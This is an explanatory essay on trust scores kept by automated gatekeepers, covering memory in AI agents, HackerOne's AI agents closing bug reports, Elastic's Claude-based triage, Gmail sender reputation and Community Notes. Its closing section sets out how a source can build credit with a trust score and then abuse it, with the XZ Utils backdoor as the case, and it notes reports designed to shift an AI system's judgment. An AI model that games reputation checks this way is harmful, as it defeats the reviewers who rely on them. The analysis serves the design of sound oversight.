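Many agents store lessons as well as past cases. After a few rejections, a gatekeeper might note that "this source pads its reports with irrelevant logs" and read the note before each later ruling. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong lesson could return after being deleted, which they call error reproduction. The lesson influences the agent's actions, those actions go on record, and the agent may later draw the same wrong lesson from that record.

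They tested it with three open models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it, on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, and then faced a fixed set of new tasks with the memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, success rates were:

- 40.6 percent for a standard agent without memory
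- 49.0 percent with stored lessons
- 49.3 percent with stored lessons and full records of past attempts
- 53.5 percent with the records alone
- 59.9 percent with the records and lessons that the agent wrote afresh for each task and then discarded.

Every kind of memory helped on average, despite the paper's title. Adding lessons to the records lowered performance, most of all for the weakest model. In a direct comparison on household chores, Llama succeeded at 54.7 percent of tasks when it discarded its lessons and 26.7 percent when it kept them, while Qwen succeeded at 96.0 and 92.7 percent. A strong model may write better lessons or be better at ignoring bad ones.

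These results favour temporary lessons but don't establish that errors pass from one lesson to those derived from it. To test this, Wang and colleagues examined lessons whose use was associated with lower success. Lessons descended from them were usually more likely to have the same problem, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, which would make both parent and descendant look harmful. The audit also lacks the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the gaps are.

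Pruning did little good. A version of an existing method called AutoRefine, which every second round deleted the worst-performing fifth of well-used lessons, beat plain stored lessons in one of the six combinations with Llama and Qwen, tied in one and lost in four. It also retrieved and wrote lessons differently, so pruning may not be the cause. Checking lessons before storage worked better. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new lesson, Qwen's success rate at shopping rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But a vetted lesson can still be wrong for the task at hand, and adding the vetted lessons to the agent that wrote its own temporary ones lowered its success rate from 56 to 44 percent.

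This suggests that a gatekeeper should keep the original items and any independently checked outcomes, and write a new summary of a source whenever it needs one. It would then no longer read an old summary as evidence. But the old summary would still have influenced past rulings, so the gatekeeper would also have to leave unchecked rulings out of the new summary to avoid learning from them again. Wang's agents had an easier problem because they learned from the simulated environment after every attempt whether they had succeeded.

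### Rulings that change who submits

In all these tests, the items don't depend on the judge's earlier rulings, whereas on a live platform those rulings affect who submits and what they send.

Some filters already learn from live use. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report that the security company Sangfor updated its safety filter six times based on live traffic, and that the update system closed 14 of 15 newly found threats in two months. That figure counts corrected false acceptances, but not the legitimate users the updates turned away. *LiSA* (2026) proposes a filter that learns from occasional user reports. These at least come from outside the filter, but users who have already left don't send any.

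To measure the whole loop, an operator would have to randomly assign sources to a judge that remembers its past rulings or one that doesn't, let both rule on live traffic for months, and track both the accuracy of the rulings and which sources keep submitting. Accuracy alone could mislead, because it may rise if the judge drives away the sources whose reports it misjudges.

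## Bug bounty platforms where AI closes reports and closures set reputation

HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outside researchers to report security flaws, already runs such a loop on real reports, though without random assignment. AI agents close many of the reports, closures change the researchers' scores, and the scores help determine which programs will take a researcher's next report.

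### From a closure to an entry rule

HackerOne's *Report States* defines several closed states for a report. *Resolved* means the company has fixed the flaw. *Informative* means the report contains valid information but needs no action, often because the problem is out of scope or the company accepts the risk. *Not applicable* means the report contains no valid, reproducible issue, and *spam* means it doesn't describe a genuine vulnerability. Duplicates of known issues have their own state.

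Most closures add or remove points. HackerOne launched the system in October 2014, and HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* gives the values as they stood in December 2015. The main ones in HackerOne's *Reputation*, the current rules, are the same:

| Closed state | Points in 2015 | Points now | Counts toward Signal now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | +7 | +7 | Yes |
| Informative | 0 | 0 | No |
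| Not applicable | −5 | −5 | Yes |
| Spam | Not listed | −10 | Yes |

Researchers start with 100 points. They now gain 7 as soon as someone triages their report, which means validating it and passing it on for repair, but lose those points if the report later ends in another state. Duplicates bring between +2 and −5 points, and bounties add 10 to 50.

Because points accumulate, a careless researcher who sends many reports can outrank a careful one who sends few. HackerOne therefore also calculates *Signal*, the average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7. According to HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, researchers have no Signal until more than three of their reports have been closed, and duplicates, informative reports and self-closed reports don't affect it.

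Each program can set a minimum Signal between −1.0 and 7.0, based on the last 365 days. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* describes 0.0 as the long-standing default for most programs. If all of a researcher's counted reports are either resolved or not applicable, about 42 percent must be resolved for a Signal of 0.0, half for 1.0 and two-thirds for 3.0.

HackerOne used to count informative reports as zeros when calculating a researcher's Signal. Under the 2016 definition in HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*, four resolved and four informative reports gave a Signal of 3.5, while today they give 7. In *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements*, johnk of HackerOne announced changes to the formula that were partly meant to reassure researchers whose reports are closed as informative.

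The harm from a false rejection now depends heavily on which state the gatekeeper picks. A researcher with two resolved reports and two closed as not applicable has a Signal of 1.0. Suppose their fifth report describes a real flaw. If the company fixes it, Signal rises to 2.2. If the gatekeeper wrongly closes the report as informative, Signal stays at 1.0. Closing it as not applicable lowers Signal to −0.2, below the usual default, and closing it as spam lowers Signal to −1.2, below even the most lenient minimum.

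Signal therefore combines two kinds of feedback. The +7 is close to outcome feedback because a company has confirmed the flaw and usually repaired it. The −5 and −10 are verdict feedback because the closure is the only evidence that the report was bad.

The 365-day window also lets a bad record expire even if the researcher submits nothing, whereas old counts in Jøsang and Ismail's formula fade only when the researcher submits new reports. But a researcher who submits nothing for a year then has no recent record.

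### AI agents that close reports

Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the start of the surge in AI-written reports to February 2026, when more advanced models and tools came out. In the third quarter, HackerOne received 130 percent more reports than a year earlier. According to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, the company counted 46,947 reports in March, about a quarter of them valid. When HackerOne introduced reputation, the average program found 19 percent of its reports valid. The two figures may define "valid" differently, but they suggest that the platform's main problem is the number of reports rather than an unusually low share of valid ones.

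HackerOne responded by requiring proof of identity for programs that pay bounties and hiring more analysts. It also expanded automatic closures from July to September. Its AI agents close reports they judge to be clearly spam, duplicate, informative or not applicable. By November, agents were processing close to half of all reports. Lee writes that HackerOne expanded the closures in stages, and only after the agents had proved more accurate than its baseline. Lee also writes that the agents match or beat the company's human analysts on these simpler verdicts.

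Automatic closures appear to affect Signal the same way human closures do. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* says that the agent can close a report itself when it has enough information and confidence, and that closing an invalid report can affect the researcher's reputation. It mentions no exemption for automatic closures, and the published point values depend only on the closed state. However, HackerOne doesn't explicitly confirm that automatic and human closures count equally.

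Signal also affects how HackerOne handles a report after it arrives. Software called TriageOne Smart Routing assigns reports to analysts based on the analysts' skills, the severity of the flaw and the researcher's Signal. Lee adds that past data help HackerOne prioritize trusted researchers over new accounts that rely only on automated tools.

Past rulings can also influence new ones without a score. HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment* describes a tool that recommends how to close a report, based partly on how the same program handled similar reports before. The tool never closes reports itself, so the automatic closures must come from another part of the system. In *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (2026), Singh and Prins promise not to train language models on confidential reports, but looking up past cases involves no training.

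Singh and Prins also write that HackerOne logs the agents' decisions and reasoning. An auditor could check a random sample of closed reports from those logs. They say that by default a person must approve sensitive actions, such as bounty payouts and changes to a program's scope, but they don't mention closures. This approval step could stop a company from paying for an invalid report, but it may not stop an agent from closing a valid one and denying the researcher a bounty.

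### How many valid reports do the agents close?

No public figure shows how many valid reports HackerOne's agents wrongly close. Lee's comparison with human analysts gives no error rate, and an agent could match the analysts while making the same mistakes. Even a low error rate could affect many researchers. If agents closed 20,000 reports in a month and were right about 99 percent of them, they would wrongly close 200 valid reports.

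The closest substitute for direct evidence comes from older models that HackerOne doesn't use to judge reports. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports and asked models to predict the human ruling. On the test set, GPT-5 rejected 9 percent of the reports that people had accepted, and DeepSeek rejected 15 percent. Both did much worse on the reports that people had rejected, and GPT-5 accepted 72 percent of them.

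Published reports are a poor sample of incoming ones, however. People had accepted 86 percent of the reports in this collection, while HackerOne found only a quarter of incoming reports valid in March 2026. A filter tuned to handle many bad reports may reject many more good ones than GPT-5 did here.

Checked precedents helped in this test, as they did in Yang's. For flaws that disclose information, Zheng and colleagues built a library of past reports with hand-checked reasons for the rejections, and showed GPT-5 the three most similar to the report it was judging. The share of bad reports it caught rose from 29 to 86 percent, and the share of good ones it accepted rose from 87 to 89 percent.

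Human rulings are also an uncertain standard, because reputation may sway analysts. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports that had received different rulings. The researcher with the higher reputation had received the better ruling in 60 percent of pairs and the worse one in 25 percent, and in the rest the two reputations were equal. But the reputations came from the researchers' profiles, so they could include points earned from the rulings being compared. The reports in a pair could also differ in ways relevant to the ruling. In one pair, two researchers reported the same weakness in websites run by different organisations, and one organisation dismissed the report because an attacker could not have changed anything sensitive on its site.

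A second test looked at reports that a model had rejected without knowing who sent them. People had accepted 59 percent of these if the sender's reputation was above the median, and 31 percent if it was below. Zheng and colleagues conclude that analysts are more lenient toward high-reputation researchers in borderline cases. But their published rates imply that people had accepted about 93 percent of all reports from the high-reputation group and 79 percent from the low-reputation group. The odds of acceptance were therefore about 3.4 times as high for the high-reputation group across all reports, and 3.2 times as high among those the model had rejected. The gap is no larger in borderline cases than across all reports, and it could mean that researchers with better reputations send better reports.

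### Trial reports as a small exploration budget

A researcher whose Signal is too low for a program can usually still send it a *trial report*. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*, each researcher has three, shared across every program whose requirement they don't meet. They can get trial reports back in three ways:

- If any of their reports, on any program, is triaged or resolved, they have three again at once.
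- If a trial report duplicates a triaged or resolved report that was not yet public, they get one back.
- If they use all three without success, they get three new ones after a 90-day pause.

Trial reports serve the same purpose as the exploratory acceptances in apple tasting. A researcher who never succeeds gets only about one attempt a month, but the allowance renews, so a low Signal alone doesn't lock anyone out permanently.

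Unlike accepting an item in apple tasting, admitting a trial report doesn't automatically reveal whether the report is good. The report goes to ordinary review, where an agent may close it like any other. Trial reports therefore give reporters a way back into review but don't correct errors of judgment made there. Suppose that all of a newcomer's reports are valid, but each has an independent one in two chance of being wrongly closed. The newcomer then has a one in eight chance of using up all three trial reports without success. If the gatekeeper instead misreads the newcomer's way of writing every time, all three will fail, and so will the next three after the pause.

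Researchers also choose which reports to send, and HackerOne advises them to send their best. The results can't show how many good reports the entry rules keep out, but a random sample of the excluded reports could.

Some people who find real problems still get little from this budget. An informative closure doesn't change Signal, but it doesn't return the trial report either, so three accurate reports about risks that companies have decided to accept lead to a 90-day pause. Someone who keeps finding real flaws just after somebody else has reported them gets the trial reports back but earns no Signal, because duplicates don't count toward it. This may be increasingly common, as Lee notes that several researchers now run AI scanning tools on the same open-source code, which produces more duplicates.

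Programs can also limit each researcher to two open trial reports or one, and some allow none. Researchers who haven't verified their identity can't submit to programs that pay bounties, but they can still submit to vulnerability disclosure programs, which usually don't pay. In one category of these, which HackerOne calls Essential, reports earn no reputation.

A wrong closure can be corrected in two other ways. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent closed, a person reviews it, and a program can reopen any closed report. Lee says researchers who disagreed with decisions were one of the biggest sources of improvement in the agents' accuracy. This feedback comes from outside the agents, but it covers only the cases where someone objected. Newcomers who doubt their own findings may not object, while an automated account can comment on every closure with almost no effort. Seeing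 that an agent has already rejected the report may also sway the reviewer, as old labels swayed GPT-4.1 in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment.

### Node.js and the newcomers without Signal

Node.js, a widely used open-source system for running JavaScript on servers, shows how quickly a program can withdraw its exploration budget. Its security team received over 30 reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, more than it could handle, so it began requiring a Signal of at least 1.0. Newcomers could still submit at first, but researchers without any Signal have been unable to report through HackerOne since 19 February, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). They can instead contact the people responsible for security releases through the messaging service Slack.

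A newcomer with a serious finding can still reach a person. But a report sent over Slack presumably adds nothing to the newcomer's Signal unless someone also files it on HackerOne, so the newcomer would first have to build a record with other programs. This works only while enough of those programs accept newcomers, because nobody could earn a first Signal if every program followed the Node.js rule. GitHub (2026) added a Signal requirement to its public program in July, also to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports. Each program that adds or raises a Signal requirement avoids some of the work of finding out which newcomers are good and leaves more of it to the other programs.

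In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), a Node.js triager describes receiving 20 to 40 reports a week in August, almost all written by AI. The count may include reports to other projects, so it doesn't show whether the entry rule worked.

The triager's standard has become much stricter. After mistakenly letting bad reports through, the triager would now "rather push back too hard" than accept another one. These lessons all came from false acceptances, because the triager would have learned nothing from talking someone out of a valid report. The triager also gives a report much more attention after realising that it comes from a human, which may help newcomers who write to the team directly and hurt those who let an AI polish their English.

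### A second gate at Elastic

According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the company received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic, which makes search and data-analysis software, uses its own AI system to examine only the reports that HackerOne's AI has marked for validation. This saves money, but Elastic's system can't find a valid report that HackerOne's AI has stopped.

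Anthropic's Claude analyses each report in eight stages. In the stage Elastic considers most important, Claude assesses who a realistic attacker would be and whether that attacker would gain anything they didn't already have. A separate Claude reviewer then forms its own view of the report before seeing the first analysis. If the two fundamentally disagree, a security engineer gets both versions. A person makes the final decision on every report. A typical report costs about $2 to process.

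The system's recommendations matched past human decisions on 85 percent of 764 reports. Elastic had tuned the system's rules on its full history of more than 3,300 reports, so this figure is probably too high if that history included the 764. The figure also doesn't measure how many good reports the system would reject. On a sample of 300 reports, agreement was 84 percent, and people had accepted 68 percent of the reports the system recommended accepting. If it recommended accepting 30 of every 100 reports, it would have been right about 20 of them and wrong about 10. The other 6 disagreements would be reports that people had accepted and the system would reject, nearly a quarter of all accepted reports. If it recommended accepting 40, it would reject only about a tenth of the accepted reports.

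Elastic found that using the historical acceptance rate for each type of flaw improved accuracy more than any other change. These rates range from single digits to above 50 percent, and the system requires stronger evidence for types that people have rarely accepted. This is in effect a trust score for a type of report instead of a person, and it could confirm itself in the same way. Suppose 10 percent of reports of some type are valid. The evidence then has to favour validity by nine to one before a report is more likely valid than not. If the gatekeeper wrongly rejects three in ten valid reports and then updates the rate from its own rulings, the rate drops to 7 percent, and the next report needs evidence of about 13 to one.

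For now, this can't happen automatically, because Elastic fixes the rules in advance, stores nothing between runs and doesn't feed the outcomes of reports back into the rules. It lists this among its defences against people who might submit reports designed to shift the system's judgment over time. But it plans to add a loop that learns from its human analysts' decisions.

Whether that loop would correct the system or confirm its errors depends on how independent those decisions are. When Elastic tested the system on its full history, it found that the rules were too strict on reports of cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. Elastic could detect this because people had ruled on those reports without seeing the system's assessment. Analysts now see the system's full assessment before they decide. If they tend to go along with it, the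 planned loop will partly feed the system's own assessments back to it. Elastic could reduce this risk by having analysts judge some reports before they see the assessment.

Reproducing a flaw provides evidence that depends much less on anyone's opinion. When the analysis recommends it, Elastic sets up a fresh copy of its software on a temporary machine that shuts down within 30 minutes, follows the researcher's steps in a container that normally has no internet access, and checks what happens. The sender's Signal and the quality of the report's writing don't affect whether the software behaves as the report describes.

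About half of these attempts confirm the finding. The others often fail because the researcher tested an old version, or they show that the supposed flaw is expected behaviour. A report can be right even if the attempt fails, because the copy may differ from the researcher's set-up. When an attempt succeeds, someone must still judge whether the behaviour is a flaw or a feature. Some of Elastic's products, for example, are designed to send requests to other servers, which counts as a flaw only if it gets around a security control.

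HackerOne has a similar agent that tries to reproduce certain flaws in an isolated browser. It returns "inconclusive" if the report lacks essential details or the test would require logging in, which distinguishes flaws it couldn't test from those it tested and couldn't reproduce. But HackerOne runs this agent only on reports that have passed its initial checks, and Elastic skips reproduction for the roughly 70 percent of reports that its analysis rejects. Since neither company routinely tests rejected reports, these tests can't show which ones were wrongly rejected.

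## Email filters and Community Notes: scores partly anchored in users' judgments

Email recipients can overrule a spam filter with one click, a check that bug bounty platforms mostly lack. Community Notes, which attaches corrections to misleading posts on X, relies on people even more, since volunteers' ratings decide which corrections appear. In both systems, though, earlier rulings affect which human judgments the gatekeeper receives or counts.

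### Gmail's sender reputation

*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) described how Gmail scored the domains that sent it mail. Gmail first checked who had sent a message, using the authentication methods SPF and DomainKeys. Each domain had a reputation between 0 (all spam) and 100 (no spam), as Metro (2007) explains in *Gmail's spam filtering*. Gmail calculated this from the filter's own rulings on the domain's past messages and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". It treated mail from domains scoring below about 5 as spam and mail from domains scoring above about 80 as legitimate, and a statistical filter handled the rest. Most domains were near one end of the scale. eBay, for example, scored 98.2.

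The clicks come from outside the filter, while the automatic rulings are verdict feedback. Suppose a charity sends its first 1,000 messages, all wanted, and the filter puts them all in the spam folder. If a click counts as much as an automatic ruling, 50 recipients must find the message and click "Not Spam" to raise the charity's score to 5. If only 30 do, the score is 3, the next 1,000 messages go to spam, and those rulings also enter the score. Gmail could give clicks more weight, but that would help only if people opened the spam folder.

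Taylor took the absence of clicks as confirmation, arguing in a passage quoted by Buchheit (2007) that domains with scores near zero must be spammy because users who disagreed would have unmarked their messages. Since users rarely feel the need to check their spam folders, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen likewise conclude in *The War Against Spam* that the filter is precise. Yet the same paper lists this habit as a problem for training, since many users hardly ever look there to report mistakes. Others read their mail in separate programs and never use Gmail's buttons.

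Users correct missed spam more often than wrongly filtered mail because they see the spam that reaches their inbox and can easily report it. A wanted message in the spam folder goes unnoticed unless the recipient is expecting it. Users are therefore least likely to correct this mistake for unfamiliar senders, who also have the shortest records.

Users' silence can also lead the filter to accept spam. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies stay in the inbox unreported, and a filter that treats those copies as legitimate will learn to let more through. Taylor and colleagues used rules of thumb to choose training examples that avoid this. They also considered sorting the spam folder by how spam-like each message seemed, which would make mistakes easier to find. But spammers often test whether their own messages get through, and the sorted folder would show them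 how close each message had come to reaching the inbox.

Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, as documented in August 2026, still show quality ratings for a sender's domains and IP addresses, along with the percentage of its messages that recipients manually mark as spam. That percentage leaves out messages that recipients move out of the spam folder. According to Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"*, mailbox providers also require complaints to stay below 0.3 percent.

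Complaint rates are outcome feedback, but they can make a heavily filtered sender look better than it is. Netimperative reports that a study by the email company Return Path found a relatively low complaint rate of 0.4 percent for senders with middling reputations, because less of their mail was delivered. If filters block 900 of a sender's 1,000 messages and three of the other 100 recipients complain, the rate is 3 percent of delivered messages but only 0.3 percent of all messages sent.

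### An audit of campaign email

An outsider can test whether a filter treats one group of senders worse than another by signing up for mail from both. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues did this during the 2020 US elections in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022). They subscribed to many candidates' campaigns from over a hundred accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and found that the services' filters were biased toward different political sides. They also studied how the bias changed when recipients read messages or marked them as spam.

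Google responded that misperceptions about how Gmail's filter works had spread and that the researchers had clarified their findings. It listed the signals Gmail uses, including the sender's domain and IP address, whether bulk senders authenticate their mail, and user feedback.

Unequal filtering doesn't by itself show that the filter made more mistakes about one side. The campaigns may have had different mailing habits, or recipients may have complained more about one party's messages. In the second case, the score would reflect users' judgments, although a subscriber who wanted both parties' mail would still lose some of it. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask a sample of ordinary recipients whether they had wanted the messages that the filter sent to spam.

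The effect of user actions is also hard to interpret. Metro's summary suggests that when a user marks a sender's mail, Gmail follows that mark for that user, whatever the sender's general reputation. A change in a test account could therefore be limited to that account. A hundred accounts are unlikely to move a score that pools the clicks of millions of users.

### How Community Notes chooses its raters

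On Community Notes, volunteers write short notes about posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the algorithm, which fits the following model to the ratings:

rating ≈ μ + h + i + f·g.

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, h is the rater's leniency and i is the note's helpfulness. f and g are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from who agrees with whom. A note appears publicly if i is at least 0.4. If i is below −0.05, its status is "Not Helpful". Most other notes stay at "Needs More Ratings".

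If μ = 0.17, a note with i = 0.4 and g = 0 has a predicted rating of 0.57 from two raters of zero leniency, one at f = 0.5 and the other at f = −0.5. Another note, with i = 0.1 and g = 0.6, has a predicted rating of 0.57 from the first rater but −0.03 from the second. Only the first note appears, because its support does not depend on the rater's viewpoint.

The algorithm then scores the raters. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from 2024, gives the formula

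score = (ratings that matched the note's final status − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / valid ratings.

A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first received a status, so raters can't gain by copying a known result. Notes that never get beyond "Needs More Ratings" don't count. The algorithm drops raters who score below 0.66, have made fewer than ten ratings, or have written notes that did badly, and then recalculates the statuses. A rater with 20 valid ratings and no abuse penalty therefore needs at least 14 matches to stay in.

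This part of the loop is closed, because statuses determine whose ratings count and those ratings determine the statuses. But the feedback is weaker than ordinary verdict feedback. Notes that divide raters by viewpoint seldom get a status, so a rater who sides with their own camp on such notes usually isn't penalized. Dropped raters can also keep rating, and the rules for valid ratings don't exclude them. Unlike a source in lock-out, they can recover, but only by agreeing with statuses that other people's ratings determined.

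### Conformity or better judgment

In September 2022, Twitter (now X) began using a similar score to decide who could write notes. According to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, new contributors start with a Rating Impact of zero and must reach five before they can write. Ratings that match a note's eventual status raise the score, and ratings that contradict it lower the score.

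Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this rule teaches raters to predict the consensus instead of reporting what they think. They followed 1,202 raters who were active before and after 1 October 2022. The correlation between a rater's ratings and how well the notes matched the rater's viewpoint fell from 0.79 before that date to 0.53 after it. Raters in the smaller camp also moved closer to the centre of the scale.

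Conformity would produce this, but so would raters starting to judge notes on their merits, as the designers wanted. Distinguishing the two requires an independent measure of the notes' quality. Ratings had also been growing less polarised for months. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) finds that polarisation declined after March 2022, when X replaced majority rule with the present kind of algorithm, even among raters active both before and after the change.

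After the rule took effect, the share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. This result is harder to explain as better judgment. Controversial notes rarely get a status, so rating them seldom earns points.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose scoring raters on consistency instead of agreement. Their method fits the model once, measures how widely each rater's ratings scatter around the model's predictions, and gives more weight to raters with less scatter. Raters who often disagree with the majority keep their influence if they do so predictably. On data from 2023 and 2024, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28 percent and the mean error by 6 percent. But predicting ratings more accurately doesn't necessarily mean finding better notes, and the method could also give more weight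 to a saboteur who rates consistently.

### Do the scores keep out coordinated abuse?

The main defence of these scores is that an open system without them would be easy to abuse. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested this by running X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters of 20,000 notes whose true helpfulness was known. Some raters deliberately marked down helpful notes. When these raters were few, the filter removed most of them or they did little damage. But when they made up about 12 percent of all raters, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer classed them as unreliable, and the algorithm published none of the helpful notes.

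The scores therefore protect against small groups by removing raters who disagree with the result, who can include honest raters who notice what others have missed. The filter also didn't eliminate ordinary errors. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm typically left more than 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished. This figure depends on the simulated population, so it isn't an estimate of the rate on X.

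A real campaign can concentrate on a single note, whereas Truong and colleagues spread their saboteurs across many. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note on one post that reached "Helpful" status about three hours after a volunteer proposed it. The poster then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of a Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day it lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that subscribers caused the change. The magazine found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

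Under the 2024 rules, the rater score would have been a weak deterrent. Subscribers without a rating record would not have counted in the second round, but those with a good record would have counted in full without risking their scores. Ratings made after a note has received a status do not count toward the rater's score unless the note later switches between "Helpful" and "Not Helpful", and this note went back to "Needs More Ratings". The rule is meant to stop raters from copying known results, but it also protects late attackers from penalties.

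### How AI writers earn the right to write

Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI accounts that write notes, but only people rate the notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the accounts gain and lose access.

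A new AI writer first submits 50 test notes to three automatic checks. At least 95 percent must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98 percent free of abuse. Another model, trained on past ratings and statuses, predicts whether people would find the notes helpful, and too many low scores keep the writer out. Notes that people would like could therefore fail before anyone sees them if they look unlike past successes. This check has stopped few accounts. Of 65 that began the process, five failed it, 13 never submitted enough notes, 15 passed but never published, and 32 went on to publish.

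After admission, human ratings determine how much the account may write, through its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes.

An AI account with 18 helpful, 3 not helpful and 79 undecided notes has a hit rate of 15 percent, which allows it 200 notes a day. At 20 percent, the limit is 500. People average a hit rate of about 1.4 percent on notes that have a status or at least ten ratings, and an AI account with that record would get five notes a day. The limit drops to two if at least eight of the account's last ten decided notes are "Not Helpful", so even the worst AI writer keeps a small exploration budget. According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, a human writer can no longer submit new notes after three "Not Helpful" results in the last five.

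The number of AI-written Community Notes has grown quickly. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4 percent of the total. In June 2026, the Community Writer, an AI writer run by X's Community Notes team, produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those rated helpful, while using 22 percent of all ratings.

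Whether AI or human notes become public more often depends on which notes are compared. R Street found that 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes became public. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the reverse for their own AI writer: 13.1 percent of its notes became public, compared with 18.0 percent of human notes. They point out that the AI notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. In June 2026, 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings a note effectively needs to become public. The lack of a "Helpful" status is not evidence that these notes are of poor quality.

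### Hidden notes and discarded drafts

Community Notes makes its hidden notes and their ratings public, so researchers can check some of what the algorithm held back. Outsiders have no such access to other people's spam folders. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events were often not shown to users. Truong and colleagues cite another study, in which users were never shown an accurate note on 74 percent of the misleading posts that had one.

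The public data includes only submitted notes, and the Community Writer discards most of its drafts. In June 2026, it wrote drafts for 76,787 posts in its largest feed but submitted notes on only 8,981 of them. Other models had rejected the drafts for the rest as unlikely to succeed, so no rater saw them. The writer also submitted some second notes on a random 10 percent of posts, but only if they had passed the same models.

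The Community Writer also deletes notes that seem to be failing, sometimes after only three ratings. Its screening model then receives recently deleted notes, along with notes rated "Not Helpful", as examples of mistakes to avoid. People provide the early ratings, but a model predicts from them that the note would fail. Deleting the note prevents later ratings that might have shown the prediction was wrong, and the deletion may count against similar drafts.

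Notes written by people provide a partial check on the model that decides which posts are worth a note. The largest feed contained 73.4 percent of the posts that later received a helpful human note. Only 55.8 percent remained after the model filtered the feed, so it discarded about one in four of the feed's posts that later received such a note. This comparison is possible only because people can write notes on posts the model rejects, and it misses posts that deserved a note but never got one. It would also become less informative if people left more of the writing to AI. Already, 42 percent of posts with a helpful note have notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but the figure would be the same if no person had considered writing one.

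## How sources exploit or damage a learned trust score

A source that understands how a trust score works can build a good one in order to misuse it, escape a bad one by changing its name, or slowly shift what the filter treats as a normal item. If the score depends on ratings from other parties, the source can also lower a competitor's score.

### Building credit and spending it

Suppose a gatekeeper lightly checks items from sources that score at least 0.9 and fully reviews the rest. It scores sources with the beta formula and always learns later whether an item was good. A source that has sent 98 good items scores 99/100, or 0.99. If it then sends only bad items, its score after ten of them is 99/110, or 0.9, so the eleventh still gets the light check. The score drops below 0.9 only after that item is counted.

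Nine good items make up for one bad item at this bar, so a patient source can send one bad item in ten indefinitely without dropping below it.

Changes to the formula alter these numbers:

| Rule | Score after 98 good items | Bad items in a row that bring it below 0.9 | Good items needed to return to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta formula, no forgetting | 0.99 | 11 | 9 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.92 | 1 | 16 |
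| One serious bad item counts as 20 | 0.99 | 1 serious item | 90 |
| Separate score for high-stakes items, none sent yet | 0.50 | Already below | 8, all high-stakes |

Forgetting limits the attack but, as with lock-out, it also hurts honest sources. The score of a source that is good 95 percent of the time would settle at 0.95 without forgetting, but averages about 0.875 with it, so the source spends much of its time below the trust threshold.

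Weighting by severity takes effect only after a serious item has got through, so it protects against the second but not the first. An honest source that makes one serious mistake also needs 90 good items to recover.

If a gatekeeper keeps separate trust scores for low-stakes and high-stakes items, a source can't use a record of spelling corrections to get a light check on a change to the login system. It has to do good high-stakes work first, which takes more effort and is more useful to the operator. But high-stakes items are rare, so an honest source with a long record may need full reviews for years.

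All these figures depend on the gatekeeper learning the truth promptly. Under verdict feedback, a bad item that passes counts as a good one and raises the source's score. Under outcome feedback, a source whose bad items take a month to cause visible harm can keep sending them for that month.

AI agents can recognise a source that misbehaves from the start. In negotiation games run by Sarker and colleagues, the agents identified the saboteur within a few games. Trust scores raised agreement rates by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the agents also received guidance on how to use them. The saboteur's goal was to make every game fail, so these games don't test a source that first earns trust and then abuses it.

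### Two years of good work on XZ Utils

The best-known case of this kind involved people and no automatic score. XZ Utils is a data-compression program included in many Linux systems. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), an attacker using the name Jia Tan spent over two years as a diligent and effective contributor. The attacker eventually gained the right to change the code directly, became a maintainer, and used that access to install a hidden backdoor. The remote-login software on Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other systems also included the affected component.

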